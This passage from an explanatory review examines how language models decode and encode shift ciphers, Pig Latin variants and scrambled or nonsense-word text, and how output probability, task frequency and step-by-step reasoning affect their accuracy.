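| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 2.5% | 2% |

The match is close enough that length alone could explain the gap. But errors are probably not independent, and the two kinds of token may not be equally hard to write, because a token of code contains only about two characters, compared with five for English.

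Other tasks provide a better comparison because the answer is about equally long in both directions. When GPT-4 had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, it scored 97% if the result was normal English and 86% if the result was backwards. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%. In another task, the models swapped each "a", "an" or "the" with a neighboring word. GPT-4 turned phrases like "even a for moment" back into English 62% of the time, but produced them from English only 5% of the time. Length can't explain these gaps, so improbable output seems to be difficult in itself. The effects of length and improbability are hard to separate in rot-13, because the text is long and improbable for the same reason.

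In one failed example, GPT-4 had to encode the sentence "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily." Its answer decodes to "In a word, govance has been frustring dayly." GPT-4 swapped the letters correctly but misspelled three words. Such mistakes are easier to make in code, where "tbinapr" looks no more wrong than the correct "tbireanapr".

### Pig Latin and Boar Etruscan

GPT-4 was better at reading Pig Latin than rot-13. It decoded 83% of high-probability Pig Latin sentences and 28% of low-probability ones. Its errors were of a familiar kind, such as decoding "yet with rust" as "yet with trust" in one medium-probability sentence.

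McCoy and colleagues scored answers slightly more generously here because some Pig Latin words can be decoded in two ways. For "identstray", they accepted either "tridents" or "strident". They also left out words such as "hour", which begins with a consonant in writing but not in speech, so that every sentence had one correct Pig Latin version.

Writing was harder. GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan, an invented version that adds "uv" instead of "ay" but is otherwise identical. The prompt explained the procedure and gave an example.

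Exact scoring makes a gap like this look larger than the difference in skill. Suppose a model converts each word correctly 94% of the time. It will get a whole 15-word sentence right about 40% of the time (0.94¹⁵). At 87% per word, that drops to about 12%. A seven-point difference in per-word accuracy is therefore enough to produce scores close to GPT-4's.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because Boar Etruscan is a rarer task than Pig Latin and its text is less probable. Many English words end in "ay", and hardly any end in "uv". McCoy and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model that included the number of tokens and GPT-2's estimate of each sentence's probability, and the difference remained significant. That helps, but GPT-2 is a much weaker model than GPT-4, and its estimates may not match the text's probability under GPT-4.

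The ending made less difference to reading than to writing. All five models in the 2024 tests decoded Pig Latin better than Boar Etruscan, but McCoy and colleagues found a significant difference only for GPT-4 and Llama 3. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote Pig Latin much better than Boar Etruscan, while Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero when writing either.

### One sentence with five endings

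Pig Latin speakers agree on how to change words that begin with a consonant, but not words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues counted these endings in the Pile, another public collection of training text, and added a fifth, "say", that never occurred there. Comparing these endings is a finer test than Boar Etruscan, because most of the words in a sentence stay the same whichever ending is used.

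The table shows what GPT-4 did with "in times of crisis, art should be pragmatic." Only "in", "of" and "art" begin with a vowel, so only they should change from row to row.

| Ending | Times in the Pile | Correct version | GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| way | 68 | inway imestay ofway isiscray, artway ouldshay ebay agmaticpray | inway imestay ofway isiscray, artway shouldway ebay ragmaticpay |
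| ay | 46 | inay imestay ofay isiscray, artay ouldshay ebay agmaticpray | inay imestay ofay isiscray, artay shoulday ebay ragmaticpay |
| yay | 26 | inyay imestay ofyay isiscray, artyay ouldshay ebay agmaticpray | inay imestay ofay isiscray, artay shouldyay ebay ragmaticpay |
| hay | 8 | inhay imestay ofhay isiscray, arthay ouldshay ebay agmaticpray | inay imestay ofhay isiscray, artay houldsay ebay ragmaticpay |
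| say | 0 | insay imestay ofsay isiscray, artsay ouldshay ebay agmaticpray | inay imestay ofsay isiscray, artsay shouldsay ebay ragmaticpray |

GPT-4 got all three words starting with a vowel right with each of the two common endings, two with "say", one with "hay" and none with "yay". In every wrong answer, it used plain "ay", the ending from a more common version of Pig Latin than the one in the prompt.

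All five answers count as failures, though, even the first two, because GPT-4 never converted "should" or "pragmatic" correctly. In four, it moved only the "p" of "pragmatic" instead of "pr", and in the other it put "pr" at the end but also left the "r" at the front. It moved both opening consonants of "crisis", so it could apply the rule to a pair of consonants, but not reliably.

In 2024 tests by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy across 100 sentences rose with the frequency of the Pig Latin ending, from 23% for the rarest of the four real endings to 42% for the most common. The effect was significant for four of the five models tested, all except Llama 3. The frequency ranking is based on only 148 mentions in all, but a search of C4 put the endings in the same order, with counts of 32, 22, 12 and 9.

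For decoding, the ending made a significant difference only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. To decode "arthay", a model only has to notice the word "art", but to encode "art" it has to add "hay" when almost every example in the training text has a different ending.

### More than a list of memorized words

A model could pass some of these tests by memorizing word pairs, such as "time" and "gvzr", without having a general rule for shifting letters. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance outside the three common ciphers fits this explanation, but other results fit it less well.

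Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, even though hardly any web text uses them. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that it had a more general method than the other models. Its accuracy was still much higher at rot-13, so the general method was either incomplete or not the only one it used. Of the other two newly added models, Llama 3 scored close to zero on ciphers, with a small rise at rot-13, and Gemini 1.0 failed on all of them.

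If a model relied on a dictionary of encoded words, it should also do much worse on English sentences with unusual words, because it is less likely to have seen the code for "emit" than for "time". The probability of the English sentence made no significant difference for Pig Latin, but it made some for rot-13, where GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of high-probability sentences, 10% of medium-probability ones and 11% of low-probability ones.

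The last two sets contain the same words in a different order, and GPT-4 did equally badly on both, so the drop probably came from the unusual words rather than their order. McCoy and colleagues think GPT-4 may have memorized the rot-13 versions of some words. The "govance" answer complicates this, since nobody publishes the rot-13 version of a word that doesn't exist. GPT-4 may have combined memorized fragments, or it may have learned the letter pairs but lost track of its position in the text. Both would give better results on common words than on rare ones, and neither is the same as being able to count 13 places through the alphabet.

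McCoy and colleagues gave models several solved examples before each question, but the models still did better on common tasks and probable sentences. In some cases the examples helped more when they resembled the new question, which also suggests that the models were not applying one general rule.

### A preference among shifts when there is nothing to decode

The experiments so far told the model which cipher it was reading. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested what a model assumes when it has no evidence. They generated 200 strings of random letters, told the model that each was text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, and asked for the shift as a number from 0 to 25. Random letters provide no evidence for any particular shift, so an ideal solver would give each one a probability of 1/26, or just under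 4%.

They tested three small models: Gemma 3 from Google, in versions with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 from Meta, with 3 billion. They didn't need the models to write an answer, because they could read off the probability of every number directly. For each prompt *i* and shift *k*, they compared the probability of *k* with that of a fixed reference shift:

*y*ᵢₖ = log [P(*k*) ÷ P(reference)]

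They treated each *y* as the model's underlying preference *u* plus random noise. When the prompts contain no evidence, the best estimate of that preference works out as

*u*ₖ = (*y*₁ₖ + *y*₂ₖ + … + *y*ₘₖ) ÷ (*m* + τσ²)

Here *m* is the number of prompts, σ² measures the noise, and τ sets the strength of the starting assumption that preferences are equal. With 200 prompts and τ set to 1, the result is close to a plain average unless the noise is very large. Raising *e* to the power of each *u* and scaling the results to add up to 1 converts the *u* values back into probabilities.

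None of the three models came close to favoring all shifts equally. The Gemma models favored a few small shifts, and the larger one put most weight on a single shift. Llama spread its weight more widely and gave more to large shifts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Caesar's own use of a shift of 3 may explain which shift the larger Gemma model favored.

This preference may have as much to do with the question as with ciphers. The prompt used the name "Caesar cipher", which could make a shift of 3 more likely, just as the word "decode" led GPT-4 to write "decryption". A model may also prefer certain numbers whatever the subject. Asking for any whole number from 0 to 25, without mentioning a cipher, would show how much of the preference applies to numbers in general.

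Cheng and colleagues were mainly studying social stereotypes and used the ciphers to test their method, so they didn't need to settle this. Their result gives some direct support to the Bayesian account's assumption that a model favors some answers before it processes the evidence. It doesn't explain GPT-4's failure on rot-2, because the prompt gave the shift and GPT-4 still couldn't apply it.

### Scrambled letters

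GPT-4 was far better at reading words with scrambled letters. Cao and colleagues reported in 2023 that it restored them almost perfectly. For example, "The nurse has thanked the pilot" might become "Hte rsnue sah nkatedh eth toilp". This may look no easier to a person than a cipher, and there is no rule for undoing the scrambling.

But a scrambled word keeps its letters. The five letters of "toilp" have 120 possible orders, and "pilot" is the only common English word among them. The rest of the sentence narrows the choice further. In rot-13, "pilot" becomes "cvybg", which shares no letters with it. A reader who doesn't know the letter pairs has only the word's length as a clue, and many English words have five letters.

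Once a model knows rot-13, a preference for likely words can only make its decoding worse, because "cvybg" can only mean "pilot", however odd the sentence. The same preference, which led GPT-4 to write "changed" for "chanted", helps with scrambled text, where a word may have several solutions and the most likely one is usually right.

GPT-4 sometimes unscrambled text without being asked. When McCoy and colleagues had it move each "a", "an" or "the" past the word before it, it succeeded on 83% of high-probability sentences but only 2% of low-probability ones. One low-probability sentence began "It few with it to lying take". GPT-4 should have left those words alone, but it rearranged the whole sentence into something closer to English, beginning "It flew with a few kinds to take the lying".

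GPT-4's success with scrambled words also suggests that handling letters was not the main obstacle in the ciphers. Scrambling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, much as a cipher does, but GPT-4 could still identify the letters. This fits its near-perfect score on the spelling check.

A fairer comparison with the ciphers would use scrambled sentences whose originals are improbable. If the original were "The god barked at the postman", a model would probably restore "god" as "dog", and the scrambled letters would not reveal the error because both words contain the same ones.

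## Does step-by-step reasoning remove the dependence on familiar patterns?

Written steps greatly reduce the dependence on familiar patterns, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they remove it. They raised GPT-4's average score on decoding single words in shift ciphers from almost nothing to 32%, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could decode nearly every word in a similar test, whatever the shift. But that test used only probable words, and when researchers gave reasoning models both probable and improbable messages, the models did worse on the improbable ones.

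### One rare task becomes many common ones

In rot-10, "pilot" becomes "zsvyd". A model that answers at once has to undo all five shifts before it writes anything, because "pilot" is probably a single token. It can't rely on memory either, since web text contains hardly any rot-10. A chain of thought can split the job into one line per letter, counting A as 0 and Z as 25:

| Code letter | Its position | Minus 10 | Position of the answer | Answer |
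|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 25 | 15 | 15 | p |
| s | 18 | 8 | 8 | i |
| v | 21 | 11 | 11 | l |
| y | 24 | 14 | 14 | o |
| d | 3 | −7 | 19 | t |

On the last line the subtraction goes below zero, so the model adds 26.

A model doesn't need examples of rot-10 in its training text to write any of these lines. The lines use subtraction and the order of the alphabet, and the only step left after them is to copy out the five answers. All three skills are common in training text.

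Familiar wording should also interfere less when a model writes out one letter at a time. In a sentence, "changed" may be far more probable than "chanted", but in a column of single letters G is not far more probable than T. Familiar wording may still interfere somewhat, because a model that has already written P, I, L and O can guess the next letter.

### The same problem in letters and in numbers

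Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested how far this works. They used seven-letter words and strings that were each two GPT-4 tokens long, so that differences in tokenization couldn't affect the results. They sorted these items into five groups by probability, from words such as "mariner" and "shrines" to strings such as "xcbrouw", and encoded 100 from each group with all 25 shifts. The prompt showed how to decode "stay" one letter per line.

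GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered immediately, and averaged 32% when it wrote out its steps. Prabhakar and colleagues then gave it the same problem in numbers. GPT-4 had to subtract the shift from each number in a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11, wrapping around at 26. It scored almost 100%, and most of its few errors came from running out of space before it finished.

So GPT-4 could do the arithmetic and keep its place in the sequence. If it had applied the rule to letters just as mechanically, it should have done about as well. The number version doesn't require converting letters to positions and back, but Prabhakar and colleagues also tried a prompt with letters that spelled out each one's position. GPT-4's accuracy rose but was still highest at the familiar rot-13, so trouble with the conversion can't be the whole explanation.

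Three factors affected how accurately models decoded shift ciphers step by step: the probability of the answer, memorization of common shifts, and small mistakes that become more likely as the shift grows. In a statistical analysis, each factor had a significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

Probability had a large effect. In rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable group and 26% of the least probable. In rot-4, a rare shift, it decoded 53% and 8%.

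### Why a shift of 25 can be easier than a shift of 12

To decode rot-25, one can move each letter back 25 places or forward one place, and the result is the same. For a shift of *n*, the shorter route has min(*n*, 26 − *n*) moves. If each move goes right with probability *r*, and errors are independent, then for a seven-letter word:

accuracy = *r*^(7 × min(*n*, 26 − *n*))

The table uses an invented value of 0.99 for *r*.

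| Shift | Shorter route | Moves per letter | Chance of decoding the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 back | 1 | 93% |
| 12 | 12 back | 12 | 43% |
| 13 | 13 either way | 13 | 40% |
| 20 | 6 forward | 6 | 66% |
| 25 | 1 forward | 1 | 93% |

GPT-4's real scores roughly followed this shape, falling as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovering toward 25. The exception was a sharp peak at rot-13, which should have been the hardest shift. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the peak to memorization. Rot-13 is especially useful here because it is both common and hard, whereas a high score on rot-1 could be due to either its familiarity or its ease.

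GPT-4 wrote only one line per letter, so its output doesn't show it counting through the alphabet in either direction. But its mistakes suggest that it used both. The shorter way to decode rot-20 is to move each letter six places forward rather than 20 back, and GPT-4 sometimes moved six places back instead. Prabhakar and colleagues found the same kind of error in rot-21, rot-22 and rot-23.

### Right steps, wrong answer

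A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Prabhakar and colleagues checked this by joining up the letters from GPT-4's steps and comparing the result with its final answer. These are the counts out of 100 words for two shifts and for the most and least probable groups:

| Words | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
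|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With improbable words in rot-4, GPT-4 got every step right 21 times but gave the wrong answer in 14 of those cases, as if its steps had produced S, T, A, Z and it had then written "stay". With probable words, departing from its steps helped. In rot-13, GPT-4 made a mistake in its steps for 84 of the 100 words but still gave the right answer for 55 of those. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in rot-13 it could also go directly from the coded word to a memorized answer, and use that answer to correct mistakes in its steps.

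They also report that, with all the shifts taken together, the final answers were generally less accurate than the steps. But the final answers were more accurate in three of the four groups in the table, so the difference evidently varied a good deal.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning depended on writing out the letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. Asking it to think of each letter silently didn't help. Many of the wrong answers were now words related to codes and computers, such as "encryption" and "Instagram".

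However, errors in the prompt's worked example made little difference. GPT-4 did about as well when the letters in the example were random, or when the example used rot-14 mislabeled as rot-13. It seems to have used the example's layout but not its rule. This isn't very surprising for rot-13, which GPT-4 had already learned.

### Near-perfect scores and thinking tokens

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. It decoded 92% of shift-cipher messages when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 had decoded 51% and 13%. So o1-preview did much better, but the probability of the answer still made a large difference.

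McCoy and colleagues tested o1 on a common and a rare version of five tasks, including rot-13 with rot-12 and Pig Latin with Boar Etruscan. It scored about the same on both versions of each task, so task frequency no longer seemed to matter. But many of the scores were close to 100%, and this ceiling effect may hide a difference that only harder tasks would show.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they chose words that all began with "i", so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters. With these words, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For the ciphers, they used less probable messages, and o1 did better with rot-13 than with rot-12, although its scores for the two had been almost equal on probable messages.

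The Bayesian account predicts this, because a preference for likely wording corrects slips in an ordinary sentence but causes them in a strange one.

When accuracy is too close to its ceiling to show which cases are harder, another measure of difficulty is the number of thinking tokens, the tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for rot-12 than for rot-13, even where its accuracy on the two was almost the same. There was a similar difference between the two acronym tasks, but not within the other three pairs of tasks.

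Some independent evidence supports treating token counts as a measure of difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models' thinking effort matches people's on problems that involve finding the best explanation for some facts. However, the counts vary from run to run, and the study estimates that even models set to low randomness need between 5 and 18 runs to give a stable count for one problem. This is less of a concern for McCoy and colleagues' results because they compared medians over groups of examples.

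Chain length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a model may decode a strange message easily and then use hundreds of tokens checking for mistakes. McCoy and colleagues raise the related possibility that o1 generates several lines of reasoning and tends to choose the one that ends in a plausible sentence. They couldn't check this because OpenAI kept the chains hidden.

### When the right answer looks wrong

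Some later reasoning models do show their chains of reasoning. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested two of them on shift ciphers, using 25 short texts in English and 25 made of invented words such as "rakibo zlmqwe". They always told the model the size of the shift. Ciphers are a good defense against contamination, which is the presence of a test's questions or answers in training text, because a tester can always encode new messages.

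When Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B had to decode the invented words, its reasoning often expressed doubt about the result because it was nonsense. The model then ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and scored zero. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, produced similar doubts on the one decoding example that Musawi and Lu gave it, because the output "does not make sense in English", but it eventually gave the right answer. It failed all five attempts at encoding. One attempt produced "udnelr" instead of "udnler", although Musawi and Lu note that R1 worked out the letters correctly in its chain of thought.

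The fullest results are for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. It wrote out the letters without being told to when decoding, but gave only the answer when encoding.

| Task | Text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, with steps | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding, with steps | Invented words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding, no steps | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
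| Encoding, no steps | Invented words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4o did better with a shift of 3 than with rarer shifts when the text was in English, but not when it used invented words. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of some English words in that shift, which would not help with an invented word like "rakibo". Each figure comes from only 25 texts, but the gap between English and invented words is too large to be due to chance.

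Not every kind of written step helped. In another version, Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table pairing every letter with its code before it answered. The pairs were always correct, but GPT-4o still got only 2% of the English texts right at shift 9, counting both directions. The table lists the letters in alphabetical order, so the model has to look up each one while it writes the answer. Working through the message instead puts the letters in the order they appear in the answer.

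### Passport numbers and Shakespeare

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *CipherBank*. They gave models three messages with their solutions, and the models had to work out the rule and apply it to a fourth. They used nine ciphers and 262 texts, most of them invented personal or business records such as "Dean holds the passport number A12345678". They prompted every model to think step by step.

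| Cipher | Rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Shifts each letter by 13 | 83.2% | 59.9% | 73.3% | 26.5% |
| Atbash | Swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on | 75.2% | 79.0% | 58.8% | 7.0% |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 63.9% | 14.9% | 10.7% | 15.3% |
| Vigenère | Varies the shift according to a keyword | 1.9% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| All nine | | 45.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 6.4% |

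Training a model to reason did not guarantee success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had the best overall score, while a preview version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.8%. But reasoning training did seem to help a model use an explanation. When Li and colleagues told the models the rule, Claude's average rose only from 45.1% to 50.4%, while R1's rose from 25.9% to 57.7% because many of its failures had come from not finding the rule.

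Accuracy was also lower because only exact matches counted as correct. Claude got 83.2% of its rot-13 answers exactly right, but on average its answers were 99.8% similar to the originals, letter by letter.

Familiar wording still helped. All seven models Li and colleagues tested did better on more familiar prose, such as quotations from Shakespeare, than on records of this kind. Claude averaged 69.1% on prose and 49.3% on records, R1 averaged 46.6% and 29.4%, and GPT-4o averaged 30.9% and 10.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models partly guess from context instead of following the rule.

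The two kinds of text differ in other ways, however. A model may have memorized a Shakespeare quotation, while the records are full of names, numbers and punctuation marks, which create more chances for error under exact scoring. The samples also seem to have been small, since most of the scores are multiples of 1/23.

A second experiment is a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues made the 40 most predictable texts messier, for example by changing "Card Number: 9876 5432 1098 7654" to "Card Numbr: 9876 54-32 1098 765four". The ciphers stayed the same, but Claude's average fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and the average for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, fell from 24.3% to 5.8%.

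Some of the models' mistakes seem similar to decoding "chanted" as "changed", but on a larger scale. One record ended "Position: Sergeant, Department: Homicide", but the decoded version ended "Position: Manager, Department: Finance", which is a sensible entry in a staff directory but has little to do with the code.

### How much of this remains in 2026?

Newer models depend much less on how common a cipher is. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 of Prabhakar and colleagues' most probable words with each of the 25 shifts, without letting the models use code. When told only to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2%, GPT-4o 79.5%, and o3-mini between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much thinking it was allowed.

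At its best, o3-mini made 10 mistakes in 625 words. Even if all ten had been at the same shift, it would still have decoded 15 of the 25 words at that shift. GPT-4 had failed at most shifts, but it was decoding whole sentences without writing out steps.

Weaker models still had more trouble with the rarer shifts. Chen and colleagues had each model write general instructions for the task after looking at three sample questions. The instructions raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 44.2% to 61.4% and GPT-4o's from 79.5% to 84.8%, and the largest models gained more on uncommon shifts than on common ones. Chen and colleagues think the instructions may have helped by explaining how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. On rot-10, the instructions improved Llama's score but lowered GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o often put S and T in the wrong places in the alphabet.

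Prompts can also distort these scores. When a prompt asked for a strategy before the answer, o3-mini's score at its best setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the format of its answers, not to its decoding.

Their test used only the most probable words, so it can't show whether output probability still has an effect. It also stopped at models from early 2025, and evidence on newer models is thin. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports an April 2026 test in which several chatbots were sent one sentence in rot-13, without being told the cipher. The sentence asked them to call Sweigart "Christopher" if they understood. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model all did. In its chain of thought, the DeepSeek model went through the message letter by letter and checked words such as "UNDERSTAND"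 as they emerged. But the test used the most common shift and an ordinary sentence, and even GPT-4 had a fair chance of decoding that combination.

Familiarity may have contributed to a failure on a much harder test. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 had to decipher text without being told its language. The letters had been substituted arbitrarily, so the text couldn't be recovered by trying 25 shifts. The results were close to random. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English, probably the language it had seen most often.

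Models working as agents can do far more than decode text. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five models on finding working attacks on encryption schemes, and their success rates on first-tier tasks ranged from 65.3% to 85.7%. In 2023, GPT-4 could decode only 2% of rot-2 sentences. But in November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some lattice cryptography, a type meant to resist quantum computers.

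These successes don't show whether the old effects survive, since a model can excel at cryptography and still misread an odd sentence in rot-12. No published test seems to have given the leading models of 2026 improbable messages in rare shifts. McCoy and colleagues' comparison of rot-12 with rot-13 would be easy to repeat, and the thinking tokens would be worth counting even if every answer were right.

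### Does running a program count as passing?

A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher without error. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write such a program and then give its own answer without running any code. Every program produced the correct output when they ran it. GPT-4o's own answers were no better than with other prompts, and it still did better on English than on invented words.

For someone who only wants to read the message, running a program counts as solving the cipher. Writing a correct program is also reasonable evidence that the model understands the rule, because the program works for every message and every shift, while a decoded sentence is a single case. But programs for Caesar ciphers appear in many tutorials, and Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorized one. A tester could avoid this problem by inventing a cipher, such as one that shifts the first letter of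 each word by 3, the second by 5 and the third by 3 again, and asking the model to write a program from the description alone.

A program's output doesn't depend on how likely a message is, so McCoy and colleagues suggest components that run Python code as a possible remedy for the weaknesses they found. For the same reason, a test of how familiar patterns affect a model's own text has to rule out code, as Chen and colleagues did.

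Even when a program does the decoding, the model has to copy the coded message into it and report the output. At either step, the model could replace an odd string with a more likely one, and it might change a correct result that looks like nonsense. Comparing the program's output with the model's final answer would catch changes to the result.

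## How do models cope with nonsense words and invented languages?

Unlike a cipher, random nonsense words follow no rule that a reader could reverse. If "norp" replaces "nurse" in "The norp has blicked the dasker", its letters give no clue to the real word. A reader can infer the meaning only from the grammar, the remaining words and the rest of the passage. Reasoning models are surprisingly good at this. Most of their translations are far from exact, but a few match the original almost word for word. Models can also follow the rules of an invented language that they know only from a description, though less reliably.

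### How to Jabberwockify a passage

When Alice reads "Jabberwocky", all she can work out is that "somebody killed something". Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, point out that Carroll gave her some help. His poem keeps many ordinary words, including "dead", and some of his inventions suggest real words, as "slithy" suggests "slimy" and "lithe". Their own procedure removes this help:

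1. A program separates each content word from its ending, so "walked" becomes "walk" plus "-ed".
2. It replaces "walk" with a random nonsense word from a database of pronounceable strings, avoiding those that look much like English words.
3. It puts the ending back, and uses the same nonsense word wherever "walk" occurs in the passage.

"A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Articles, pronouns, prepositions, most auxiliary verbs, numerals, capitals and punctuation stay the same.

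Because the substitutions are consistent, the result is a kind of code. Its key is an arbitrary list of word pairs that the model is not given, whereas a shift cipher has only 25 possible keys. The prompt includes instructions to translate the passage into ordinary English, ignore any resemblance to real words, and avoid placeholders such as "something".

### Federal law in nonsense and in blanks

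Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated a nonsense-word version of a passage explaining that US federal law overrides state law. Gemini 3 Pro translated a harder version, in which the word BLANK replaced every content word.

| Original | Nonsense version | Translation from nonsense | Translation from blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States, federal law has priority | In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol | In the United States, federal law has supremacy | In the United States, federal law has precedence |
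| the state law is invalidated and the federal law is followed | the strith phlaint is whoaped and the sprarb phlaint is glorked | the state law is invalidated, and the federal law prevails | the federal law is upheld and the state law is overturned |
| the labels of medical devices | the thwirrs of scrorch psugs | the labels of cigarettes | the labels of cigarette packages |
| When Massachusetts passed a law | When Splisk gninched a phlaint | When a state enacted a law | When Massachusetts passed a law |

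Some of the clues are easy to see. The capitals in "the Staught Splunk" suggest a place. "Sprarb phlaint" and "strith phlaint" are two kinds of the same thing, and one has something "over" the other. "For glauge" at the start of a sentence probably means "For example". No single clue points to law, but few other subjects fit all of them.

The blanks hide which law is state and which is federal. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the federal law first, where the original has the state law, but it still had the correct law prevail, presumably by using background knowledge of American law.

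The example in the original passage was a dispute over hearing aid labels, which neither model recovered. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, use the same passage and report that no model has ever mentioned hearing aids. They take this as a sign that models reconstruct the text instead of retrieving it. "Massachusetts" is harder to explain, because nothing in the blanked version points to that state. Gemini 3 Pro may have been trained on the passage, which comes from the supplement to a 2020 paper, or on text about a similar case.

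### How close are the translations?

For their main test, Lupyan and Yang used 150 passages, 50 each from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction, with an average length of 557 tokens. The translator was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to a medium level of reasoning. To score a translation, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *u* and *v*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

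similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The translations averaged 0.59, where identical texts score 1, and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Any two podcasts have something in common, so Lupyan and Yang also compared each translation with a random original from the same genre, which gave an average baseline of 0.43. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it is only 28% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

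The average score of 0.59 is also hard to interpret. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that between about 0.3 and 0.7, a translation with the right gist but wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details.

A translation can score above average and still miss the subject of the original, as one of Lupyan and Yang's examples shows. The original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture on a hillside. When the model saw only this sentence in nonsense words, it wrote about a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. When it also saw the rest of the passage, it wrote about a young person playing near a path. This scored 0.64, above the average for the main test, although it left out the horse, the grass and the sunshine. Many of the 150 translations may similarly follow the original's sentence structure but miss its subject. Lupyan and Yang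 plan to score gist and detail separately. Another option would be to give people only the translation and ask them questions about the original.

### What helps a model guess

Podcasts were harder to translate than fiction or screenplays. Passages with a higher share of function words, such as "over" and "which", were easier to translate, and so were nonsense words that occurred several times. Giving the model a passage one sentence at a time showed that more context helped, even when the context was also nonsense.

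The model did best on words that are common in English, such as "thank", "know" and "want". The frequency of the original word in English predicted success more strongly than the frequency of its replacement in the passage. This resembles the preference for probable output that led GPT-4 to make errors when decoding ciphers, although here it helps, as it did with scrambled letters.

Lupyan and Yang also removed clues one kind at a time. Scores fell when they removed auxiliary verbs, auxiliary verbs and prepositions together, most punctuation, or capitals and numerals. But replacing every content word with BLANK did not change the average score, which amazed them. If repetition makes nonsense words easier to translate, hiding it should lower scores. The scores did vary more, as some passages became impossible to recover and others were translated much better than before. Perhaps nonsense words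 both help and distract a model, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

### Did the models already know the texts?

GPT-5.1's best translation, which scored 0.99, was of a passage from *Great Expectations*. The model turned "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz" into "My father's family name being Pirrip". The name Pirrip can't be inferred from grammar, so the model must have recognized the novel. This is an unusual kind of recall, since the model had to identify the passage from its function words and sentence structure.

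To find out how much recall matters, Lupyan and Yang matched nine published texts with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The published texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine pairs, the test could easily have missed a real advantage for published texts.

A model can also recognize the subject of an essay it has never seen. A sentence in one essay introduces Chow Mo-wan, a film character who moves into an apartment with his spouse. The nonsense version names him "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", but GPT-5.1 called him "Chow", presumably because it recognized the plot of *In the Mood for Love*, a well-known film. The translation scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored 0.54.

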